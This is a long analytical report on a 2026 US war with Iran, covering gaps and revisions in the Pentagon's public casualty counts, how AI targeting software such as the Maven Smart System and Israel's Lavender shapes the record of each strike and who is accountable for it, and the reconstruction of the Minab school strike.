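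### The count from February to June

The United States attacked Iran mostly from the air, but about 50,000 American troops were stationed around the Middle East, many within range of Iranian weapons. On March 1 an Iranian drone hit an operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American troops. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that drones may explode closer to soldiers' heads than roadside bombs did in Iraq and Afghanistan. Beynon (2026) reported in *Traumatic brain injury emerging as signature injury in Iran war* that by late March an American official was calling brain injury the war's signature wound.

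When the first ceasefire began on April 8, DCAS listed 13 deaths and 372 wounded, or 385 casualties. Another page of the same database, updated the same day, listed only 357 wounded.

The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, later obtained more detailed records through a Freedom of Information Act request. They list just over 400 casualty incidents between February 28 and April 8, including at least 170 head injuries and 17 life-threatening casualties. The records provide a useful check on the official count at the ceasefire:

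| Service | Wounded in DCAS on April 8 | Incidents in the released records |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 251 | More than 270 |
| Navy | 63 | 64 |
| Air Force | 39 | 51 |
| Marine Corps | 19 | 19 |

The two sets of figures are close, and somebody hurt twice would appear twice in the released records, so DCAS seems to have included most of the injuries from hostile action in this phase. But it published only monthly totals, so the public could not see which days were especially bad. The released records show 70 casualties on March 18, which the Pentagon never announced. More than two dozen are listed as the result of enemy attack, and the rest have no listed cause.

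The official total kept rising after the ceasefire, to 428 dead and wounded. On April 21 it dropped to 413, because 15 wounded service members had disappeared from the Defense Casualty Analysis System (DCAS). The Intercept's *U.S. Casualties in Iran Are Still Rising* reports that the Pentagon had not explained the change almost two months later. The two DCAS pages had also differed by 15 on April 8, so staff may simply have been reconciling them, although no official has confirmed this. A defense official told The Intercept it was impossible to know whether the analysts were "grossly incompetent" or under orders to manipulate the figures.

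By mid-June, when the two countries agreed to a second ceasefire, the total had reached 426. It still appeared to omit two crew members of an Army helicopter that an Iranian drone had brought down on June 8.

### The injuries and deaths of July

Fighting resumed on July 7. Ten days later, Iranian missiles and drones hit a base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. A fourth soldier died in Iraq the next day during the controlled detonation of an Iranian drone, according to *U.S. troops killed recently were moved from the Iran war death toll* (Toropin, 2026).

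Iran had already struck American forces in Jordan three times that week and injured dozens of them, but the Pentagon had not disclosed this. Central Command (CENTCOM) had described its air strikes as retaliation for attacks on ships and never mentioned the attacks on bases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon withheld dozens of U.S. military injuries in Iran war* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, quotes two justifications from unnamed military officials. One said the command did not have to release information about injured troops, especially those who quickly returned to duty. The other said disclosure could help Iran aim its missiles. That is a reasonable concern about disclosing the time and place of a particular strike, but a casualty total for the whole region would help Iran much less.

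On July 20 the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, acknowledged that nearly 100 service members had suffered "some degree of injury" since July 7. He said that 96 percent had returned to duty and that most had minor concussions. A day later, DCAS still listed nobody wounded in July, as twelve Democratic senators pointed out in a letter released by Senator Kelly's office (2026). Central Command may have stayed silent because it has no obligation to announce injuries, but that would not explain why DCAS listed none, since the database is supposed to include concussions from enemy attacks.

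Returning to duty also does not mean someone has recovered. A neuropsychologist told The War Horse that most people with mild brain injuries recover fully. But an Army colonel injured at Port Shuaiba in March has since had persistent headaches and trouble seeing.

On July 21 the database listed 18 deaths and 482 wounded for the war. Within two days it listed 14 deaths and 420 wounded, according to ABC News' *Pentagon lowers count of Iran war dead and wounded* (2026). The new total left out the four soldiers killed in July. On July 22, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had saluted as their coffins arrived at Dover, in front of photographers. For a few days the public had photographs of the coffins but no official total that included these deaths, the reverse of what would have happened under the old ban on such photographs.

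On July 26 the four names reappeared in a new category, "Overseas Operations", which began on July 7 and also listed 207 wounded. ABC News' *Pentagon quietly updates how it categorizes Iran war casualties* (2026) added the two categories together and got 18 deaths and at least 624 wounded. That was 142 more wounded than on July 21, even though the number listed under the war's own name had fallen. The Pentagon did not make clear whether all 207 were casualties of the conflict with Iran.

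*Sixty More U.S. Soldiers Reported Injured in Iran War* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added 60 wounded in a week, bringing the total to 758 by August 25. An unnamed government official told Turse that the Pentagon had been "slow-walking" the figures for weeks to reduce criticism after the July attacks. Late diagnoses of brain injuries could cause a similar delay.

### Deaths missing from the database

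On September 18 The Washington Post reported that at least 22 service members had died, four more than DCAS listed. *US troop deaths in Iran war exceed Pentagon count* (Shakil and Acharya, 2026) attributes this figure to five officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal data. A sixth official put the number at 23 but said that some of the unlisted deaths had no direct connection to the conflict. Hegseth called the report "a complete lie" but did not give another figure.

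Three weeks later, the Pentagon raised its count to 21. The Jerusalem Post's *US updates count of service members killed in Operation Epic Fury* identifies two of the three additions. One was Major Sorffly Davius of the Army National Guard, who died after a medical emergency in Kuwait on March 6. The country's top military officer publicly honored him among the war's dead that month, yet he was missing from the database for seven months. The other was a sailor who died by suicide.

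The correction makes Hegseth's blanket denial hard to defend, but it only partly confirms the Post's report. Davius's death was certainly missing from the official count when the Post published, but the sailor died in September, possibly after the article appeared, and the third addition remains unexplained. The new total was still below the 22 deaths the Post's sources counted.

As of October 9, the official total was 21 dead and 865 wounded, according to *Is the Pentagon's public count of U.S. military deaths in the Iran* (2026) from The Dispute Index, a site that tracks public disputes. The table shows how the total changed.

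| Date | Deaths listed | Wounded listed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | 13 | 372 | The Intercept |
| Mid-June | 13 | 413 | The Intercept |
| July 21 | 18 | 482 | Toropin |
| July 23 | 14 | 420 | ABC News |
| July 26, both categories | 18 | 624 | ABC News |
| August 25, both categories | 18 | 758 | Turse |
| October 9, both categories | 21 | 865 | The Dispute Index |

Hostile action caused only 11 of the 21 deaths, so there were about 79 wounded for every death from hostile action, compared with about nine in the Iraq war. Part of the difference may come from better diagnosis of concussions, which the military often missed in Iraq. Still, most of the military's own casualties in the Iran war were injuries, many of them invisible, and a voter who followed only the death toll would have missed them. These figures don't measure how much the injuries would have affected support for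 the war.

### Error or concealment

The Pentagon's explanations for removing the four deaths are hard to reconcile. In July it blamed "temporary data disruptions", and Parnell accused reporters of inventing the claim that the removal was deliberate. About a week later, the Pentagon told The New York Times that it classified new casualties as overseas operations because Epic Fury had ended, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Found a New Way to Undercount U.S. Casualties in Iran*. The Pentagon therefore chose to use a separate category, although a technical fault during the change could have made the names disappear for a few days. The administration had declared Epic Fury over in early May, yet the database initially counted July's deaths under it. Trump wrote on July 21 that the "Iran Military Conflict" had claimed 18 lives.

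NOTUS's *The Pentagon Faces Questions After Casualties Disappeared From Public Tracker* reports that unnamed sources told The New York Times the administration removed the four deaths because they came after the April ceasefire. This account matches the Pentagon's later statement but does not explain why officials wanted to divide the count.

Critics in Congress suspect that the Pentagon created the new category for legal reasons. The category begins on the same date as the new 60-day period that the administration claims under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on unauthorized hostilities. House Oversight Democrats (2026) called it a "grave possibility" that the Pentagon had created it to support that claim. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, accused the Pentagon of pretending there had been two wars. The matching dates are suggestive, but officials who sincerely regarded the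 July fighting as a new operation would have chosen the same date.

The broader charge of a cover-up relies heavily on one unnamed official, whom The Intercept quotes in several articles and who also blames incompetence. The publication of 207 wounded on a new page also counts against an attempt to hide them. Even Adam Smith and Chrissy Houlahan, two senior Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee, called the incomplete death toll a "mistake" when they criticized it in October.

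The evidence of deliberate withholding is strongest for the three earlier strikes in Jordan, because officials defended their silence as a choice, citing security. Nobody has shown that they were trying to protect support for the war. Farah's account of Al Asad makes a political motive plausible, since Trump was president then too, but it is not evidence of what officials decided in 2026. House Oversight Democrats asked the Pentagon for a record of every change to the database and the reason for it. The senators asked who had authorized the silence about Jordan. The answers could help show whether casualties were left out by clerical error or on orders.

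## What AI-assisted targeting does to the record of a strike

Reporters noticed that names had vanished from the Pentagon's casualty count because the database was public and they could compare one day's version with the next. The military keeps its records of how it chooses targets secret, so reporters cannot compare those. AI decision-support systems could make these records more complete, because software can save every search, label and approval. But the systems also let fewer people choose more targets, so fewer people witness each decision.

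### From data to strike in the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, partly because its drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The software first combines data from many sources (179 in Central Command's version in 2024). Computer-vision models then detect objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around possible targets on the user's screen. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search thousands of these detections for patterns and suggest what to do next.

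An analyst confirms or rejects each label, but approving a strike is a separate decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, explained the process in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion. A three-star commander usually decides whether to hit a target, and the most sensitive ones may go to the defense secretary or the White House. In deliberate targeting, staff nominate and vet a target ahead of time. In dynamic targeting, they react to something that has just appeared, and approval can take less than ten minutes.

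Maven also ranks the aircraft and other weapons available for the strike by distance, fuel and time needed. The user can order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can review damage reports afterward and produce new target lists within minutes.

Public descriptions do not specify how much of this Maven saves or for how long, so the table lists the records each step could leave and who would probably have access to them.

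| Step | Possible record | Likely readers | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data come in | Dated images, intercepts and database entries | Analysts cleared for each source | The data as they stood that day, including anything that conflicted with them |
| Software proposes a target | The label, its ranking and the software version | Analysts and some engineers | The same software and data, to repeat the result |
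| An analyst checks it | Who confirmed or rejected it, and when | Supervisors | Time spent, files opened and proposals rejected |
| A commander approves the strike | The order, legal advice and expected civilian deaths | The commander's staff and lawyers | Everything the commander saw |
| Forces attack | Weapon, time and coordinates | Operations staff | A full list of strikes |
| Staff assess the damage | Video, images and a report | Intelligence staff and civilian harm reviewers | The original video, to compare with evidence from the ground |

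More than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). But an account does not necessarily give someone access to the records of a particular strike, and the group that chooses a given target may be very small. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

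This saving in staff also removes potential witnesses like those who exposed My Lai, because a team of 20 has far fewer members who might tell a reporter that a target looked doubtful. The remaining staff may also know less about the evidence. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering the data. That was a poor use of their time, but it meant they knew where the data came from.

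### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from officers who used it. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army had checked a sample of Lavender's identifications and found that about 10 percent were wrong.

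Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 21 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. These figures do not show how many people Israel attacked, because it did not strike everyone on the list. Abraham's sources were describing errors in identification, though Steven Feldstein, in the panel discussion, described the 10 percent as an error rate for strikes. By the sources' measure, a strike that killed a correctly identified militant along with his family would not count as an error.

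A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where the military had previously produced about 50 a year. The 20-second reviews concerned Lavender, not the Gospel.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was allowed to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* also reports the military's position that human analysts make the final decision and comply with the law of armed conflict. The military's account and the one it disputes could both be partly true, since an officer under pressure can complete a required check in 20 seconds. Records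 of when officers opened and approved each file would settle much of the dispute, if the software kept them and the military released them.

### What one target every 86 seconds means

The United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). In a sworn statement quoted by Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described a longer period. He wrote that American forces had used Maven to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Dividing the time by the number of targets gives the average interval between them:

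| Reported pace | Average interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 173 seconds |
| 300 to 500 targets a day, after three weeks | 173 to 288 seconds |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 253 seconds |

The third row is a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026), and the last is a White House figure. If Stanley's 96 hours began with the war, the second, third and fourth days averaged only about 333 targets each.

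These intervals measure the time between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. Feldstein said that 1,000 strikes a day left about 70 seconds for each decision. The correct interval is 86 seconds, and it would be the time available for each decision only if one team handled every target in turn. If 100 teams had reviewed targets in parallel, each could have spent 2.4 hours on every target it reviewed. Much of the work may also have been done before the war. Shanahan assumed, for example, that the site of the school in Minab was already on a standing list of targets.

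The pace limits how much time people can spend on each target. If a team of 20 works 12-hour shifts and handles 1,000 targets a day, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's time for checking the images and estimating civilian deaths. A team of 2,000 could spend 24 hours of work on each. To estimate the real figure for Iran, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets and how much of the work they had finished before February 28.

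### More strikes than anyone can investigate

If a team of investigators needs five days to establish what happened at one site, it would need about 178 years to examine 13,000 targets. Twenty teams could instead examine a random sample of 400 strikes in 100 days. If 10 percent of those strikes had harmed civilians, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

A random sample requires a complete list of strikes, and only the armed forces have one. Outsiders have to start from reports of deaths, which have the same gaps as any incident count. And if the missile strike on a family's house was not in the sample, the family still would not learn why they were hit.

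The military's own reviewers face the same workload with fewer resources. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has shut down most of its civilian protection work and halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing. AI did not cause those cuts, but they came just as it was helping to increase the number of strikes. Hudson points out that no rule requires the military to pause or allow an independent audit after a strike gravely harms civilians.

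Investigators in Iran also have to determine which country attacked. When senators pressed Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, about civilian casualties, he attributed at least a dozen incidents to a partner's munitions. According to the panel's moderator, he strongly implied that the partner was Israel. The two militaries could check this by comparing their strike lists, but a reporter with only a crater and a few metal fragments may not be able to tell which of them was responsible.

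### Who is responsible for a mistake

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Nearby, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's software detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat.

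The military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the radio network NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The public learned of the software's part in the attack only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Until then, reporters had no reason to ask what the software had detected, how certain the detection was, or what the commander had been told about it.

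The commander's decision still mattered, because detecting a vehicle does not identify the people inside as enemies. International law holds people and states responsible, whatever software they use. But a mistake can result from an old database entry, a wrong label, a hurried check and a commander who trusted all three. Each person can truthfully say that somebody else supplied the faulty information.

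*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that investigators should look at the whole targeting process, not only at whether an AI made an error. A system can work as designed and still pass on bad intelligence faster than people can question it. People may also accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

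Several teams could share responsibility for a strike before AI-assisted targeting, as they did for the 2010 convoy attack in Uruzgan. Investigators could reconstruct that mistake because they had a transcript of what people said to one another. When an analyst confirms an AI system's target with a click, there may be no conversation to transcribe.

### Secrecy and commercial software

Central Command published fact sheets listing the weapons it used against Iran but left out Project Maven, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed. Shabibi writes that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

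Even the identity of the AI models emerged gradually. In March, sources told The Washington Post that Anthropic's model Claude was embedded in Maven and helped with the first day's targets. In a sworn statement in June, Stanley instead credited a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Common Dreams reports that he made the statement in a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, accuses xAI of operating gas turbines illegally. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that the filing connected Grok to targeting support but did not describe it as making battlefield decisions by itself. Both models may have been in use, perhaps for different tasks. An investigator trying to reproduce a recommendation would need to know which model and version produced it.

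Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because the companies that own targeting software may not let even the military inspect all of it. The Brennan Center warns that this makes it harder to find biases that lead the software to misidentify civilians. In 2025 the Army called a battlefield communications system designed by Palantir and Anduril a "black box" because it could not tell whether unauthorized people were able to open its applications and data. The problem did not concern Maven, and the Army has apparently reduced it, but it shows that a buyer cannot assume a system will keep reliable access records.

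### How software could protect civilians and leave a better record

A commander who approves a strike over the radio may leave only a recording or a line in a logbook. Software can save the image an analyst looked at, the time of each click, the name of the person who clicked, and the rejected targets. If reviewers approve 999 of every 1,000 proposals, either the software is extremely accurate or they are hardly checking. Independent analysts could find out which by rechecking a random sample of the approved targets.

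Operators can also use this software to look for civilians. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check requires an operator to search the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the search always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide list of protected sites. Commanders can add other data, choose the radius, and require several checks before a strike. Palantir also offers AI tools that scan news reports, aid workers' documents and social media for signs of civilians. An analyst can confirm or reject what the tools find.

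The results of these checks depend on their settings and data. A search within 100 meters will miss a hospital 150 meters away, and the No Strike List can be out of date. A log that recorded only "check completed" could make an inadequate search look adequate, so the log would also have to include the search radius and the date of each list.

After the Minab school strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the targeting system. It can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. It still cannot correct the military's official databases by itself. That restriction is sensible because automatic corrections could introduce new errors, but it means a person has to act on each warning.

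Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* proposes further uses, such as no-strike lists that update as civilians move and faster assessments of civilian harm after a strike. The article, written by a former employee of the Pentagon's civilian protection center, reports no sign of dedicated Pentagon funding for such tools. Palantir may see a market for them, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* reported in November 2026 that the company was emphasizing civilian protection.

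Evidence that AI has made strikes safer is still lacking. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The system has improved much since then, and a wrong label does not lead to a strike if an analyst catches it. Shabibi studied American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Project Maven's AI in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and he found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. But the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes there that year and was carrying out more of them, so the increase does not show that AI caused the harm.

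Shanahan wants the military to compare the error rates of people, machines and the two together. He points out that people make many mistakes too, and that critics sometimes hold machines to a higher standard. Comparing error rates would require detailed logs like those described above, along with reliable evidence of who was at each site.

### Which logs exist and who has read them

The best-known internal records that outsiders have read are civilian casualty assessments from the earlier air war in Iraq and Syria, which The New York Times obtained. In one, reviewers concluded that an object on the video had been "a person of small stature", a child who died in the strike. The files cover reported deaths and do not record how software proposed the targets.

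No outsider is known to have read Maven's logs for the strikes on Iran. Stanley's sworn statement suggests the Pentagon can at least count the targets Maven helped it attack, but a count does not show what the software contributed to each one. After strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior American official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets. Newswav's *We want to use it for everything* reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Either the military did not record the use of AI in each strike, or the people who answered could not find the record.

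Maven already has a tool for sharing some of its contents, called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, it tracks requests to release intelligence to allies and automatically sends those allies whatever the rules allow. The Pentagon could presumably use something similar to prepare strike records for a congressional committee or a court, so the technology is not the main obstacle. Several senators have proposed requiring audit logs or incident reports, but a log would help the public only if somebody independent could read it.

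### When no person sees the target

A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its guidance. The Iran war has provided little evidence about autonomous weapons, because most of Iran's attack drones followed preprogrammed routes and the American software proposed targets for people to approve.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and two senior reviews, one before design and another before the weapon enters service. The Brennan Center notes that broad human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may satisfy the human-judgment requirement. An officer could therefore authorize a weapon to attack armored vehicles within a ten-kilometer square for two hours without seeing any of the vehicles it hits.

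If an AI-guided weapon destroyed a school bus, the officer who had entered its instructions could tell investigators why it was searching that area, but not why it selected the bus. To find that out, they would need the sensor images, the software version and the instructions. Some of these records may be lost, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys any data stored on board, and jamming can stop it from sending images back. Submarine drones are often out of contact, so two on the same mission could be running different software versions.

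If an autonomous weapon sends its data before impact or carries a recorder that survives, its strike could be easier to investigate than one that depends on a frightened soldier's unreliable memory. The designer has to build in this recording, because an investigator cannot recover an image that nobody saved, and there is no drone crew to describe what it would have shown.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo dated November 30, 2026, sets a target of October 1, 2027, for it to begin operating, DefenseScoop reported in December. The House's version of this year's defense bill would have an existing office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, write doctrine for using unmanned autonomous systems. According to Just Security, the provision mandates compliance with safety and legal requirements but prescribes no specific safeguards.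 A single command could require every unit to save the same sensor data and software versions. This would be much easier to arrange before the weapons are in wide use than after a disputed strike.

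## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, and most of the dead were children. The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon; a Tomahawk flies to coordinates people have given it. No American was close enough to see the dead, Iran shut down the internet that day, and President Trump blamed Iran. Even so, within two weeks the public knew that the United States had probably hit the school and that old intelligence was the likely reason.

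### The school and the strike

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. and phoned parents to collect their children. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and offered a ride to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was coming. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. According to Amnesty International, the provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45, half an hour after state media announced that schools were closing.

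Nobody outside the military has established how many missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit directly. A Bloomberg investigation, summarized by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, counts two missiles at the school and its grounds. Either way, an investigator would want to know whether anyone could have stopped any later missile after the first landed.

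The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Between 2013 and 2016, Iran fenced it off from the base, removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Some pupils were children of IRGC officers, and others came from local families of the Baluch minority.

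### Why the death tolls differ

By the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies, though many were in pieces and they thought they had missed some. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterward. A CNN report carried by KEYT instead gives the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. This may be the source of the toll of about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). If the 168 already included the adults, the total of 182 would count them twice.

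In early April the Iranian prosecutor in Minab announced a lower, final toll of 156, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The toll consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Many reports and several American senators called the school a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys. The Associated Press explains that boys and girls used separate rooms.

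Airwars spent months searching public sources for names and identified 157 people, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. It puts the toll between 157 and 168. Its list has three more children and two fewer parents than the prosecutor's count, possibly because some of the children who died were not pupils. The Associated Press's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) still gave a toll of more than 165 in June, but two weeks later the agency was using Airwars' names. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), 25 Democratic senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths, a figure that had been in the American press since March.

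| Source | Date | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | Early March | 168 | – |
| Minab prosecutor | Early April | 156 | 120 |
| Associated Press | June 18 | More than 165 | – |
| Airwars | By early July | 157–168 | 123 |
| 25 US senators | July 13 | At least 175 | About 120 |

Airwars' figure is the best supported, because it rests on a list of names that anyone can check. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), although the mission may have relied on some of the same names. The senators' 175 is probably too high. The early numbers came from a chaotic site and from a government with a reason to publicize the deaths, and the later ones were lower, although counts usually grow as researchers find more of the dead.

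### How the public learned who was responsible

Reporters could not visit Minab, so they began with visual evidence. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images, social media posts and verified videos to show that a precision strike had badly damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base. On March 5, Reuters reported that an initial military investigation had found that American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

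Three days later, Iran's semiofficial Mehr News Agency posted a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next to the school. The investigative group Bellingcat confirmed where it was filmed, and weapons experts thought photographs of missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The video does not show the missile that hit the school, and Iranian media could have supplied fragments from somewhere else. But the satellite images did not come from Iran, and the findings of the American military's inquiry matched them.

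Trump still blamed Iran. On March 10 Defense Secretary Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. The same day, according to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report. On March 11 several news organizations described the military's preliminary finding. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) attributed the finding to two American officials and noted that it contradicted the president. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation, which Lonsdorf (2026) said on NPR was meant to determine how the mistake had happened, not whether the United States had made it.

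Officials still did not accept responsibility. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the case was more complex than most because the school was "on an active IRGC cruise missile base". Al-Monitor (2026) reports that archived copies of the school's website show it next to an IRGC compound, and that Iran called statements like Cooper's a "baseless fabrication". Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, reminded Cooper that the Pentagon had accepted initial responsibility for earlier mistakes before finishing its investigations. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in the 2021 Kabul strike after 19 days.

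In June, Trump came close to admitting that the US carried out the strike. Asked whether he would hold anyone accountable, he said, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, a reprint of an NBC News report. Later that month he told reporters that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that he did not think it was "us". He also said he had not read the Pentagon's report.

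### Why the school was still a target

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target information to military commands, still labeled the building as part of the naval base. Central Command officers reportedly used that label to create the coordinates for the strike without checking it against recent images.

According to the senators' letter, which relies on press reports, a US government analyst wrote in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. An official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The Decoder adds that the DIA was behind schedule in moving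 from one intelligence database to another.

The military also had a more general warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly alerted users to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored the alerts. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that two of the sources said senior commanders did so for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists for the start of the war. The senators replied that the administration had spent weeks planning the attack. Their objection is reasonable, because an analyst could have checked a fixed building at any point in those weeks.

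Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection may also have removed a last chance to correct the wrong label. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. But the cuts did not cause the mistake, which had gone uncorrected since 2019 under three administrations.

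Each of these facts was available inside the military well before the public heard it:

| Fact | Someone in the military knew | The public learned |
|---|---|---|
| The building appeared to be a school | 2019 | After the strike |
| American forces had probably hit it | Within hours of the strike | March 5 |
| Old information had caused the mistake | Within days | March 11 |
| What the full investigation had found | April | September, from unnamed officials |

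The second row relies on Bloomberg's reporting, which DeCamp cites. The official who spoke to the Associated Press was more cautious, and said the military knew at once that it had fired at targets nearby but needed time to confirm that it had hit a school.

### What AI contributed

The evidence that AI picked the school by mistake is much weaker than the evidence about the old database entry. Many people suspected AI because American forces used Maven, their targeting software, throughout the campaign.

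| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The target information was years out of date | Preliminary inquiry, satellite images, several officials | Very well |
| Users bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources | Fairly well, but not officially confirmed |
| Maven recommended the school site | A Bloomberg report | Plausible, but no records are public |
| Overreliance on AI contributed | Officials describing an unpublished investigation | Plausible, but the details are unknown |
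| AI looked at a school and mistook it for a military building | None made public | Speculation |

In March, officials blamed the mistake on ordinary human error and said new technology was unlikely to have caused it, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates this finding.

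Both accounts can be right if the software passed on the old label and automation bias led people to accept it. Just Security raised this possibility in March, arguing that AI may have "laundered" the label by making it look like the result of fresh analysis. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had mostly done what their programmers intended, which would fit that explanation.

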